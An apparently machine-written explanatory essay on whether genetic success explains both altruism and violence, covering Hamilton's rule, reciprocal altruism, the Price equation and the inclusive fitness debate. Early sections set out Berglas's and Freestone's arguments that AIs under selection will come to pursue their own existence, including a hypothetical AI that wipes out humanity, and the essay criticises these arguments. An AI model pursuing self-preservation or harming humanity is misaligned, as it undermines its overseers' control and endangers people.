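# Can one goal, such as genetic success, explain both altruism and violence, and what follows for predicting designed minds?

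## The claim that one goal explains both kindness and killing

Several writers on evolution and on artificial intelligence hold that a parent who dies saving a child and a raider who kills a neighbour for his land both serve one goal, the spread of their genes. Some add that artificial minds will come to serve a similar goal. The claim about genes grows out of Darwin's theory of natural selection, in which a heritable trait becomes common when its bearers leave more descendants than others do. It appeals largely because a single principle would explain love, loyalty, theft and war. Most of the trouble comes from the word "goal", which can mean either the reason a behaviour evolved or what an animal wants when it acts.

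### Genes, fitness and relatedness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that influences how a body, including its brain, develops. Genes come in variants. Suppose people with one variant are a little more likely to jump into a river after a drowning child, and more of their children live to have children of their own. The variant then becomes more common without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that a "gene for altruism" is shorthand for a gene that makes altruistic behaviour somewhat more probable.

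Biologists measure success in this process as fitness, the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. This count leaves out the organism's effects on its relatives, who carry copies of the same variants. Relatedness (r) measures how much more likely another individual is to carry those variants than a random member of the population. It is ½ between parent and child and between full siblings, ¼ between grandparent and grandchild, and ⅛ between full cousins. It is negative when the individual is less likely than a random member to carry them. Inclusive fitness adds an individual's effect on its own reproduction to its effects on everyone else's, each weighted by r. A variant that leads people to die for their nephews can therefore spread if it meets the condition given by Hamilton's rule.

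The same calculation applies to raiding. If men who killed their neighbours raised more children on the captured land, a genetic variant that made such killing more likely would spread too. The children the victims would have had would count against the variant only to the extent that the victims were related to their killers.

### Berglas's argument

Berglas (2014), in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, made the boldest version of the claim. The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as making paper clips. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro added that nearly every such mind would also try to stay in existence and gain resources, because these are instrumental goals, useful for almost any purpose. Berglas argues instead that existence is the one final goal,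 which all others serve, because whatever fails at existing soon disappears. Apple trees bear fruit because people look after trees that do. People throw away a toaster that fails to toast, and the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue would have turned it off if it had played badly.

In people, genes are what go on existing, so the goal of continued existence explains the parent who dies for their family. Berglas wrote in the discussion under the post that dying to protect one's family "makes sense if necessary", since the genes are what count. The same goal also explains the raider, because people owe their land and resources to "often quite vicious battles won and lost by our long forgotten ancestors".

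Berglas argues that people do not notice the goal they serve because morality hides it. Tribes do better when their members follow rules, and people who believe the rules are moral facts follow them more reliably. Rule-breakers risk ostracism or punishment and so have fewer grandchildren. Selection therefore favoured a sincere belief in right and wrong, which "blinds us to our underlying super goal". Most people who see an old woman leaving an office with her pension never think of killing her for it, even if they would certainly get away with it. Berglas counts altruism among the "unexpected" subgoals that the drive to exist has produced in humans. People help their children, family, tribe and wider community, in that order, and they also like to be liked.

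Berglas finally applies the argument to machines, and compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. In Berglas's example, one of several paper-clip-making AIs loses its goal through some error and pursues only its own existence. It would in time displace the others because it would have no clips to make. It would also have no children and little need for partners, so Berglas finds it hard to see what would make it altruistic.

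The same principle, genetic success, is used to explain the raid, the rescue and leaving the pensioner alone. Berglas notes that killing people for money tends to lead to jail, which makes it harder to raise grandchildren. A commenter in the discussion concedes that natural selection "can explain just about anything". Even before it is applied to machines, the principle predicts very little unless someone specifies in advance how much each act helps or harms genetic success.

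Critics also offered suicide, celibacy, and self-sacrifice for strangers as counterexamples. Berglas replied mainly that these are rare. That is a fair answer if the claim is about what selection usually produces, but not if it is that every agent has only one ultimate goal, since one sincerely celibate person would refute that. Berglas also allows for "suboptimal divergences" that selection will probably correct later, which concedes that a person can hold a goal that does nothing for the supposed ultimate one.

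### Alexander's and Freestone's versions

The biologist Alexander (1987) made a more careful version of the claim a generation earlier, in *The Biology of Moral Systems*. He held that lifetimes evolved to promote the survival of an individual's genes, through offspring and other relatives, and argued expressly against the individual's own survival as the point of a life. Animals run large risks for status and mates, and most organisms live for less than a year, which would be odd if selection had been maximising lifespan. Some adult butterflies have no mouthparts or gut, and do nothing but find a mate and lay eggs. Alexander described such reproductive effort as "phenotypically altruistic but genetically selfish", meaning that it uses up the body while it spreads the genes. Anyone who calls the goal "existence" therefore has to say whose existence they mean, and for the butterfly and the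 drowning parent it cannot be their own.

Alexander disagrees with Berglas about what people want. Alexander argues that most people, if asked what their interests are, "would usually give wrong answers", because nobody knew of genes before the twentieth century and humans could not have evolved to act on knowledge no one had. They could, however, have evolved to behave as though they knew. Alexander adds that nothing obliges people to serve their genes, and that those who understand their evolutionary past may be able to live contrary to it.

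In *There is only one goal*, Freestone extends the claim to anything that lasts. The main example is a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each cell releases a signalling molecule and makes light only when the concentration around it is high, which happens when many of the bacteria crowd into the squid's light organ. The light camouflages the squid against the night sky, and the bacteria get sugar in return. Freestone argues that the glow exists because it perpetuated the bacteria, and that every other "goal" in nature exists for the same reason. The same would hold for an AI, since one that did not perpetuate itself would disappear.

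Freestone admits that this is tautological and that nothing conscious need be involved. The step from there to "only goal" is doubtful. An agent must exist to do anything, but that doesn't make existence its goal, just as every car journey needs fuel but fuel is rarely the destination. Freestone also imagines an AI that wipes out humanity and then stops because it has "no drive for its own ongoing existence". If such a machine is possible, self-perpetuation is not the goal of every machine. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes an argument similar to Berglas's, but with intelligence instead of existence as what selection among competing agents would favour.

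### Supergoals and subgoals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length study of how to build a benevolent AI, defines goals precisely enough to test these claims. A goal is a description, held in a mind, of a state of the world that the mind acts to bring about. A subgoal is desirable only because of what it is expected to lead to. For example, someone opens a car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and works to earn money. A supergoal is valued for itself, and the mind's other goals get their value from it.

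A subgoal's value can be calculated from the value of the goal it serves. In Yudkowsky's example, a goal has a desirability of 14.81, and an event has an 83 per cent chance of bringing it about. The event inherits a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the chance drops to zero, so does the inherited desirability. This gives a practical test for telling the two kinds of goal apart, since a holder who learns that a goal no longer serves any other will drop it if it is a subgoal but keep it if it is a supergoal.

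Yudkowsky also separates goal-oriented behaviour from goal-oriented cognition. A thermostat steers a room towards 73 degrees without any picture of a room at 73 degrees. A mind with goals has such a picture and chooses its actions by comparing the picture with the results it expects. Steering alone therefore does not show that a system has a goal. Yudkowsky doubts that people's supergoals sit at any single level. One could look for them in a person's stated philosophy, in the emotions, or in pleasure and pain.

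### Why a trait evolved and what moves the animal

Biologists call the reason a trait spread its ultimate cause and the mechanism that produces it in the living animal its proximate cause. The ultimate cause of a bird feeding its chicks is that birds which did so left more descendants. The proximate cause may be just the sight of an open beak. Philosophers, however, use "ultimate" for a kind of proximate cause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) use "ultimate desire" to mean a desire that a person has for its own sake, which is a supergoal.

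The same distinction applies to altruism. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproduction and raises another's, whatever the motive. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case. Psychological altruism is acting out of a concern for another's welfare that is not a means to one's own. Neither implies the other. A kindness to a stranger may leave everyone's number of offspring unchanged, and a selfish act may happen to increase someone else's.

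Doris and colleagues point out that parents who care for their children for the children's own sake are psychological altruists but typically not biological ones, because biologists count children as part of a parent's own reproduction. If a parent drowns while saving two children who both grow up, and would have had fewer than two more by surviving, the death increases the parent's own reproduction. An aunt who drowned saving two nephews when she could still have had children of her own would be an altruist in both senses.

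The raider may be neither altruistic nor selfish. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, observed that revenge makes people want someone else to be harmed. That desire is not a concern for the victim's welfare or for the avenger's own advantage, since he can ruin himself to satisfy it.

### Three readings of the claim

"Kindness and killing serve one goal" can therefore mean three things.

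- On the selection reading, one criterion, the spread of genes, explains why both kinds of behaviour evolved.
- On the as-if reading, organisms behave as though they were trying to maximise that criterion.
- On the motive reading, the organism's own mind holds genetic success as its supergoal.

Alexander defends the first two readings and rejects the motive reading, at least for conscious knowledge. Berglas's examples of the apple tree and the toaster support at most the selection reading, but Berglas also describes an underlying supergoal to which morality blinds us, which sounds like the motive reading.

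The selection reading can be true while the motive reading is false. Suppose that parents in some ancestral population differed, partly because of their genes, in how much they cared about their children, and that the children of more devoted parents survived more often. Devotion would then spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biological altruism, parents who really care would pass on more of their genes than parents who only pretend to. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* likewise treats psychological altruism as a possible proximate mechanism for spreading genes. On this account, the parent in the river wants to save the child for the child's own sake. Yudkowsky's test separates the two readings. If the parent learned that a hospital had swapped two babies and that this child carried none of the family's gene variants,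 love for the child would persist, whereas a concern that was only a subgoal of genetic success would lapse.

The same applies to the raider. A quick temper towards rivals might have spread because it won men land for their children, but the raider himself wants only his neighbour dead. He might go ahead even if told that the killing would start a feud and cost him his sons, whereas somebody whose supergoal was to have descendants would stay at home.

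Selection can explain a behaviour even when the animal is not acting as if its goal were to maximise its inclusive fitness. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, and the hosts raise the chicks. Selection explains why hosts feed the young in their nests, since those young are usually their own. But a host feeding a cuckoo chick is not behaving as if it had that goal.

### Evidence for each reading

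Models of when a variant can spread and counts of who reproduces support the selection reading. So does evidence that help often goes where the models predict. Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin, and in several bird species helpers are much more likely to assist relatives than unrelated pairs. This evidence doesn't show what motives an animal has, since ants and termites fit the selection reading very well and presumably have no conscious intentions.

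To test whether animals behave as if they were maximising genetic success, researchers have to vary what an animal stands to lose or gain from an act, or its relatedness to the others involved, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The most informative tests use situations that the animal's ancestors seldom met, where an animal following a rule of thumb would behave differently from one that really maximised its genetic success. Human adoption is hard to explain as maximising genetic success, since adoptive parents generally spend years raising children who are not their kin and get little back that would help them reproduce.

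Testing the motive reading requires evidence about what people want, which the psychologist Daniel Batson collected in a 1981 experiment. Students watched what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks that clearly distressed her. The experimenters then asked whether they would take her place. Some could leave at once if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The experimenters varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values were either very similar to the student's own or very different. If people help only to end their own discomfort, an easy exit should reduce helping even when empathy is high. But students who felt empathy for Elaine tended to help whether or not they could leave.

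Doris and colleagues find these results impressive but not conclusive, because some helpers may have feared punishment by God, from whom an experimenter cannot hide their choices. That dispute hardly matters for the motive reading. Whether a student took the shocks for Elaine's sake, to escape distress or to please God, the student's supergoal was not genetic success. An evolutionary biologist might still offer a selection explanation of why resemblance stirs sympathy, perhaps that people who resembled each other were often kin, but the student would still have been thinking about Elaine.

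## Theory: how one rule of selection favours both helping and harming

The selection reading needs a single calculation that comes out positive for some rescues and some killings. The British biologist William Hamilton supplied one in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). Earlier mathematical models of natural selection left almost no room for a trait that on average harms its bearer, so animals that followed them would have shown no social behaviour beyond mating and parental care. Hamilton started from parental care. A gene that makes parents sacrifice for their young can spread because each of the young has a one-in-two chance of carrying it. A full brother or sister has the same chance, so a gene that makes animals sacrifice for their siblings might spread too.

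### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a share p of a population carries a variant that makes its bearers help a certain kind of relative. Each act of help costs the helper c offspring and gives the relative b extra ones. To keep the counting short, let offspring simply copy their parent's variant. (Hamilton worked with sexual reproduction and reached the same condition.)

1. The c offspring that the helper gives up would all have carried the variant, so the act removes c copies.
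2. Of the relative's b extra offspring, a fraction r carry the variant because the helper and the relative both inherited it from a common ancestor. The rest carry it only as often as anyone else does, which is p. The act therefore adds b × [r + (1 − r)p] copies.
3. The whole population gains b − c offspring. Just to keep its share, the variant needs p(b − c) extra copies.
4. The variant becomes more common if b[r + (1 − r)p] − c is greater than p(b − c). This simplifies to (1 − p)(rb − c) > 0. Since p is less than 1, the condition is rb > c.

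Suppose one individual in ten carries a variant that leads it to give up one offspring (c = 1) so that a full sibling (r = 0.5) can have three more (b = 3). On average, the act removes one copy of the variant and adds 1.65, a net gain of 0.65. The population grows by two offspring, so the variant needs only 0.2 extra copies to keep its one-in-ten share.

Hamilton called the unrelated part of step 2 the "diluting effect". It changes how fast a variant spreads or declines, but never whether it spreads or declines. A variant that gives its benefits to siblings, for example, spreads half as fast as one that gives the same benefits to its bearer.

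The derivation assigns every effect to the individual who causes it. One could instead add up the help and harm each individual receives, but that would require knowing the genes of all its neighbours. Inclusive fitness counts effects the same way as the derivation, so it leaves out the effects of others' help or harm on an individual's own reproduction.

The algebra still holds if b is a harm or c is a gain. In general, selection favours an act when its effect on the actor, plus r times its effect on the other party, is greater than zero. The rule therefore covers robbery and killing as well as help.

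### Four kinds of act

Hamilton sorted social acts by who gains and who loses. An act is mutually beneficial if both parties gain, altruistic if the actor loses and the other gains, selfish if the actor gains and the other loses, and spiteful if both lose. In the cases below, gains and losses are counted in offspring.

| Act | Effect on actor | Effect on other | r | Inclusive fitness effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
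| Helping a full sibling | −1 | +3 | 0.5 | −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 |
| Robbing a stranger | +2 | −5 | 0 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| Robbing a full sibling | +2 | −5 | 0.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Killing a full sibling | +3 | −5 | 0.5 | 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 |
| Harming a negatively related rival | −1 | −5 | −0.3 | −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 |

In the table, helping a sibling and killing one come out exactly equal. Kinship raises the gain needed for selection to favour harm, but it doesn't rule harm out. According to Hamilton, selection favours taking from a brother if the taker can use at least half of what the brother loses. The killer keeps three fifths, which is enough, but the robber keeps only two fifths. Between half-siblings the threshold drops to a quarter, and between strangers any gain is enough. By the same reasoning, an animal in Hamilton's model would give its life to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers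 or eight first cousins.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, applied this to fights. Suppose two evenly matched animals can each expect one unit of reproduction if they leave each other alone, and a fight would kill one of them. Strangers should fight if the winner can expect more than one unit. Siblings should fight only if the winner can expect more than one and a half, because the winner also loses half the value of its sibling's reproduction. Hamilton pointed to wasps whose larvae grow up inside another insect. In species that lay one egg per host, a larva tries to kill any other it meets there, whereas larvae of species that lay several eggs together don't fight even when crowded. This pattern fits the rule, although Hamilton admitted that larvae sharing a host need not be full sisters.

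Animals that cooperate for mutual benefit may also later kill each other. Young queens of the ant *Lasius niger*, probably unrelated, dig a nest together and later fight until usually only one is left. Hamilton considered a simplified case in which each queen is equally likely to be the survivor. Joining a group of n queens then improves a queen's chances if the group is more than n times as likely to establish a nest as a queen alone. If a lone queen has a 10 per cent chance of success and a group of three has a 45 per cent chance, each queen in the group has a 15 per cent chance of ending up with a nest.

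### Spite and negative relatedness

In 1964 Hamilton expected selection to remove any act that harms both parties, which is correct as long as r is zero or more. His 1970 paper *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* allowed for negative values. Suppose half of a population carries a variant, but only 35 per cent of the victims' offspring would. Relatedness is the second share minus the first, divided by the share of non-carriers in the population, so r = (0.35 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.3. The spiteful act in the table destroys one of the actor's offspring and five of the victim's. Of these six, 1 + (5 × 0.35) = 2.75 would have carried the variant, or 46 per cent. That is below the population's 50 per cent, so the variant is slightly more common among the offspring that remain.

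Such a low r is rare. In a freely mixing group of N individuals, the average relatedness to the others is −1/(N − 1), so an r of −0.3 would require a group of four or five. In a large population, spite requires a way to identify individuals unlikely to carry the variant. Hamilton's second 1964 paper had already described a possible mechanism, a cluster of genes that produces a visible feature, the ability to notice it in others, and a response to it. Individuals with these genes could help those who looked like them and direct fighting or robbery at those who didn't. Some bacteria do something similar, releasing toxins that kill strains unlike their own.

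### Defending the nest

A honeybee worker that stings a large intruder leaves its barbed sting in the wound and dies. Hamilton described the aggression of such workers as "one of the most conspicuous features of their altruism". Suppose a guard dies killing raiders and so loses the one offspring it could have had. As a result, its siblings have six more offspring in total, and the unrelated raiders have twenty fewer. The sum is −1 + (0.5 × 6) − (0 × 20) = +2. The guard's act is both altruistic towards the nest and lethally violent towards outsiders. Without the siblings the sum would be −1, so selection favours the violence only because of the kin it protects. If the raiders came from a neighbouring nest and their relatedness to the guard, r, was 0.1, their losses would reduce the sum to zero.

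Hamilton gave some comparative evidence that fierceness is associated with giving up reproduction. Queens are more reluctant to sting than workers, and honeybee races in which workers often lay eggs tend to be milder than those in which they rarely do. However, larger colonies are also fiercer, perhaps because they can spare a worker more easily, so relatedness is not the only thing that varies in these comparisons. Caleiro notes in *Altruism* (2021) that many accounts of altruism treat conflict between groups as the cause of cooperation within them. Multilevel selection, which counts the success of groups as well as individuals, is one framework for this idea.

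### Reciprocal altruism

Under this rule, selection does not favour making a sacrifice for a stranger who never returns the favour. Hamilton discussed bees that share an entrance tunnel, where one guards against parasites while the others forage. A bee that skipped its turn on guard would seem to do better than the rest. Hamilton tentatively answered that it would expose its own brood to parasites along with the others'.

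Robert Trivers gave a more general answer in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). In his example, a drowning man has a one-half chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning with him. The rescuer gains nothing unless the help is returned. If the man he saved later rescues him from the same danger, each has swapped a one-half chance of death for a chance of about one in ten.

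Reciprocal helping is vulnerable to cheating, and whether a cheat does better depends on how likely the two partners are to meet again. Suppose that in each round both can help, that the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3, and that the chance of another round is w. Two reciprocators each net 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A cheat gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating does better if 2/(1 − w) is greater than 3, which means w must be more than one third. In general, w must exceed c/b, where c is the helper's loss and b is the other's gain. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

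Reciprocity therefore has a built-in punishment: a cheat loses all later help. Trivers thought that selection would also favour active retaliation, which he called moralistic aggression. Indignation stops a helper from giving to someone who gives nothing back, and threats may make a cheat reciprocate. He suggested that in extreme cases the group might injure, exile or kill the offender. A strategy of exchanging favours can thus lead to violence between neighbours even when neither wants the other's land.

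Most reciprocal help is not biological altruism by the definitions used here. If the returned favour adds more to the helper's lifetime reproduction than the original favour took away, the exchange is delayed mutual benefit. The help is altruistic only if it lowers the helper's lifetime reproduction overall.

### Is the explanation circular?

With three quantities to choose, anyone can make the rule fit a behaviour after the fact. In the discussion of *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, for example, a critic said that people have goals unrelated to survival, and others answered that art grew out of courtship display and that people dance to attract a mate. Nobody proposed a measurement that could have shown these explanations to be wrong.

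One suggestion in the thread could be tested. A participant cited two studies by Iemmola and Ciani's group, which reported that the maternal female relatives of homosexual men have more children than other women. The proposed explanation is that some genetic factors raise fertility in women and also make homosexuality in men more likely. This explanation would have failed if those relatives had no more children than other women.

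The rule also specifies when kin selection can favour celibacy, suicide and sacrifice for strangers, which critics offer as counterexamples. If a monk would otherwise have had two children, kin selection can favour a disposition to celibacy only if his siblings raise more than four extra children because of it. Family records could show whether they do. A suicide must likewise give relatives enough extra children that, weighted by r, they outnumber the children the person would still have had. For strangers, r is zero, so saving any number of them cannot offset the children the person would have had. Selection should therefore eliminate a disposition to die only for strangers who can never return the help, directly or through kin.

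A single heroic death doesn't refute the rule, because Hamilton tied behaviour to the average relatedness across many similar situations in a species' past. A man who drowns saving a stranger may have a disposition to rescue that mostly saved relatives and neighbours. That answer is reasonable, but without separate evidence about the past it makes the argument circular again. Hamilton was open to the same complaint, because in his section on anomalies he attributed every known exception to either misinterpretation or "a biological error". For example, emperor penguins that have lost a chick reportedly try hard to foster another's, and Hamilton suggested that a penguin without a chick in its brood pouch might have trouble conserving heat.

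The best reply to the charge is a prediction that Robert Trivers and Hope Hare derived in 1976, before looking at the data. Male ants, bees and wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, so all of a father's sperm are genetically identical. As a result, a female is related to her full sisters by ¾ but to her brothers by only ¼. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so she does best when the colony invests equally in both. Her workers do best when it invests three times as much in their sisters as in their brothers. Queens and workers should therefore be in conflict over the sex ratio, which nobody had any other reason to expect.

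The same rule predicts when workers should destroy one another's eggs. Hamilton showed that if a queen mates equally with n males, the average relatedness between her daughters is ½ × (½ + 1/n). A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of that. If the queen mates with one male, it is ⅜, more than the ¼ between a worker and her brother, so the worker should prefer nephews to brothers. If the queen mates with more than two, it falls below ¼, and the worker does better if the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Hamilton's figure of eight matings for the honeybee gives a relatedness to nephews of about 0.16, and honeybee workers do eat eggs that other workers lay. *A misguided attack on kin selection* (2010), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, describes sex-ratio conflict and this kind of policing as findings that were "otherwise completely unexpected".

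Other evidence fits well but counts for less, because Hamilton already knew of it when he wrote. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, about when chicks begin to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days, while noddies, which nest in trees, never do. Hamilton also recorded cases that went against his expectations, including a moth that scatters her eggs although she probably mates only once.

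The explanation is circular if researchers infer b and c from the behaviour they want to explain, because it then can't fail. They can test it by getting r from pedigrees or DNA and b and c from counts of offspring.

### The 2010 attack and the replies

Hamilton's most famous application of his theory turned out to have many counterexamples. He suggested that a female ant, bee or wasp might spread more genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters, because unusual genetics make full sisters in that group very closely related, and that this helps to explain why sterile workers evolved there several times. But many species with sterile females, such as termites, lack these genetics, and many species that have them produce no sterile females. The ant specialist E. O. Wilson at first championed the theory but later told The New York Times (2010) that it was "getting tattered".

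In August 2010 Wilson and the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita published a broader attack, *The evolution of eusociality*, in *Nature*. (Eusocial species have castes, at least one of them mostly or wholly sterile.) They argued that Hamilton's rule holds only under narrow assumptions, for instance that selection is weak and the effects of separate acts simply add up. Where it does hold, they said, ordinary population genetics gives the same answer without it. In their model, daughters stay at a defended nest because a gene variant suppresses the urge to leave. Close relatedness within the colony then results from how colonies form and does not explain why workers evolved.

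Wilson's evidence counts against Hamilton's hypothesis about ants, bees and wasps more than against the rule. Termites are as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring, so sterile workers can evolve if staying home adds more siblings than the number of offspring they give up. In 2011 more than 130 biologists signed a reply in *Nature* that defended inclusive fitness and listed the areas where it had made successful predictions. In 2015 Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller reworked the 2010 model and found that it relied on an unstated assumption of high relatedness throughout. When they let relatedness vary, it made a large difference to whether workers evolved. Coyne welcomed their paper in *New paper shows that Nowak et al. were wrong* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). Their result refutes the claim that relatedness is a mere by-product, but it doesn't answer the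 complaint about adding up effects.

### What counts as a cost

A joint raid shows why that complaint has kept the argument going. Suppose each raider loses 1 unit of fitness by going and gains 3 only if their partner goes too. The partners are strangers, so r is zero. When a share p of the population consists of raiders, a raider finds a willing partner with probability p and nets 3p − 1 on average. Raiding spreads if more than a third of the population already raids and dies out if fewer do. Between full siblings, it would spread even from very low numbers, because a raider's sibling is a raider at least half the time.

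If c is only the fitness a raider loses by going, then for the strangers rb is 0 and c is 1, so Hamilton's rule implies that raiding should never spread. That is wrong whenever p is above a third. Most theorists who call the rule fully general define b and c statistically, by fitting a straight line to how fitness varies with each partner's genes. The fitted cost here is 1 − 3p, which is 0.4 when a fifth of the population raids and −0.5 when half does. With this definition the rule always gives the right answer, but the "cost" becomes a gain when p is above a third, even though the raid itself is unchanged.

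The economist and theoretical biologist Matthijs van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that no data could violate the rule when costs and benefits are fitted in this way, which is the circularity objection stated precisely. As a remedy, van Veelen (2025) proposes in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* a family of rules, one for each way in which fitness can depend on the two partners' traits. The simplest covers traits that affect only their bearer. Hamilton's rule adds an effect on the partner, and a rule that David Queller published in 1985 adds a term for what happens when both partners act, as in the joint raid. Every rule in the family gives the correct direction of selection for any data, but the appropriate rule is the one whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes.

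Van Veelen concludes that researchers should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and find out which version applies to which behaviour. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that researchers rarely test the rule by estimating all its terms. More often they compare species or groups to see whether higher relatedness goes with more help. Van Veelen replies that all twelve studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests tried to check something that could not have failed. But he agrees that higher relatedness can still be expected to go with more help in a large range of cases. This helps the selection reading, because much of its evidence comes from such comparisons.

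Van Veelen overstates the result when he says in *The science of sacrifice* (2025), a University of Amsterdam press release, that it closes the debate. One reviewer hoped for reconciliation in "the inclusive fitness wars" but suspected that most theorists would carry on as before, and doubted that field researchers could measure all the extra terms. The mathematician Benjamin Allen is also more cautious, writing in a commentary for the same journal, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), of a framework that "is taking shape". Both camps accept that genes spread according to their effects on copies of themselves, and that selection can favour helping relatives even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction. They disagree about whether one short formula usefully summarises every case.

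### From the selection reading to the as-if reading

Hamilton also claimed that species that follow the model should evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The 1964 mathematics supports this as-if reading only in part. Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness in the population always rises when individuals only help one another. When they may also harm one another, selection still pushes towards higher average inclusive fitness but can overshoot and lower it, so the proof is weaker for harming than for helping. The proof also concerns a population average, and van Veelen showed in 2007 that concluding from it that each individual maximises its own inclusive fitness requires further assumptions.

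In *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (2006), the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen tried to fill the gap with a formal argument connecting changes in gene frequency to the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available option. His argument leaves out traits whose effect on fitness depends on how common they are, which excludes the joint raid and probably a good deal of fighting. Stuart West and Andy Gardner defend the as-if reading by pointing out that an animal can influence its own acts and their effects on relatives, but not what its neighbours do to it. If selection designs animals to maximise anything, they argue, it should be the part of fitness that the animal controls, and Hamilton's definition isolates that part by leaving out the effects of others.

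Lutz Fromhage and colleagues agree that organisms look designed to maximise something, but dispute what. They would count all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to relatives' help, and add its weighted effects on relatives. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* defends Hamilton's version, citing its record of testable predictions about sex ratios, parasite virulence, and signals between parents and young. But it calls the idea that organisms appear designed to maximise fitness "an incredibly useful approximation", which is a weaker claim than a theorem about every animal.

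Even where the approximation is good, maximising inclusive fitness need not mean leaving more descendants. Suppose everyone in a population starts robbing strangers on the terms in the table. Each gains 2 offspring by robbing and loses 5 by being robbed, ending up with 3 fewer. Hamilton's inclusive fitness leaves out what others do to an individual, so by that measure each has gained 2. A robber whose supergoal was to leave descendants would have good reason to seek a truce.

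## Theory: when the interest of the individual merges with that of the group

A band whose members didn't rob one another would raise more children than a band of robbers, but a lone robber inside the peaceful band would raise more children than his neighbours. Selection between groups and selection within them can therefore favour opposite traits. George Price published an equation in 1970 that, with a later extension, measures the two effects separately.

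### The Price equation

Suppose a population consists of groups of equal size. P is the share of a group's members who carry a trait, and W is the average number of offspring per member. In one generation the trait's share of the whole population, p, changes by Δp, where

w̄Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(WΔP)

Here w̄ is the average number of offspring in the population. The covariance Cov(W, P) is positive if groups with more carriers have more offspring per member, so it measures selection between groups. E(WΔP) measures selection within groups by averaging the change inside each group, giving more weight to groups with more offspring.

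In a simple example, two groups have ten members each, one with eight altruists and the other with two. Each non-altruist has 1 + 2P offspring, where P is the proportion of altruists in its group, and each altruist has 0.2 fewer than the non-altruists in its group. Offspring inherit their parent's trait.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.500) |
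| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Altruists after | 19.2 of 24.4 (0.787) | 2.4 of 13.6 (0.176) | 21.6 of 38 (0.568) |

Altruists lose ground in both groups, yet gain ground overall because the group with more of them produces nearly twice as many offspring.

Members of the first group average 2.44 offspring, and those of the second average 1.36. In the first group, the share of altruists is 0.3 above the population average and the mean number of offspring is 0.54 above it. Both are below average by the same amounts in the second group, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162. Within each group, WΔP is −0.032. Dividing both figures by w̄ (1.9) gives +0.085 between groups and −0.017 within them, or +0.068 in total.

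Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. On average, altruists make up 68 per cent of an altruist's group, compared with 32 per cent of a non-altruist's. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness r between an individual and its group. Each altruist adds b = 2 offspring to the group and gives up c = 0.2 of its own, so rb − c = 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52. Multiplying by p(1 − p), which is 0.25, and dividing by 1.9 gives the change in the altruists' share, again +0.068. Group members need not share a recent ancestor, because r is positive whenever altruists live mostly among altruists.

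These altruists do worse than their neighbours but lose nothing overall. Each one gives up 0.2 offspring and adds 0.2 to every member's total, including its own. Altruism in these groups would spread even without this exact balance, as long as each altruist gave up fewer than 0.72 offspring.

### Group selection and kin selection

In the example, r is also the share of the trait's total variation that lies between the two groups (0.09 out of 0.25). Saying that the groups are very different is thus equivalent to saying that their members are closely related. Many theorists therefore treat group selection and kin selection as two accounts of one process.

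Critics say each account leaves something out. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson objected to averaging over groups. Altruists average 2.16 offspring and the others 1.64, so someone who saw only the last column of the table would conclude that altruism increases reproduction. They would miss that altruists have fewer offspring than the non-altruists in every group.

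Price's version can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose the trait is sharp eyesight, which gives its bearer 0.2 extra offspring and affects nobody else. The group with eight sharp-eyed members has more offspring per head, so the equation attributes 36 per cent of the trait's spread to selection between groups, although living in a group makes no difference to anyone. The equivalence is mathematically correct, but researchers can't use it to determine whether groups really competed.

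Both versions also describe only one generation. If the two groups in the example never mix or split, the overall share of altruists peaks at about 0.70 after five generations and then falls towards zero, because their share keeps shrinking within the group that by then makes up nearly the whole population. Altruism lasts only if something keeps recreating the differences between groups.

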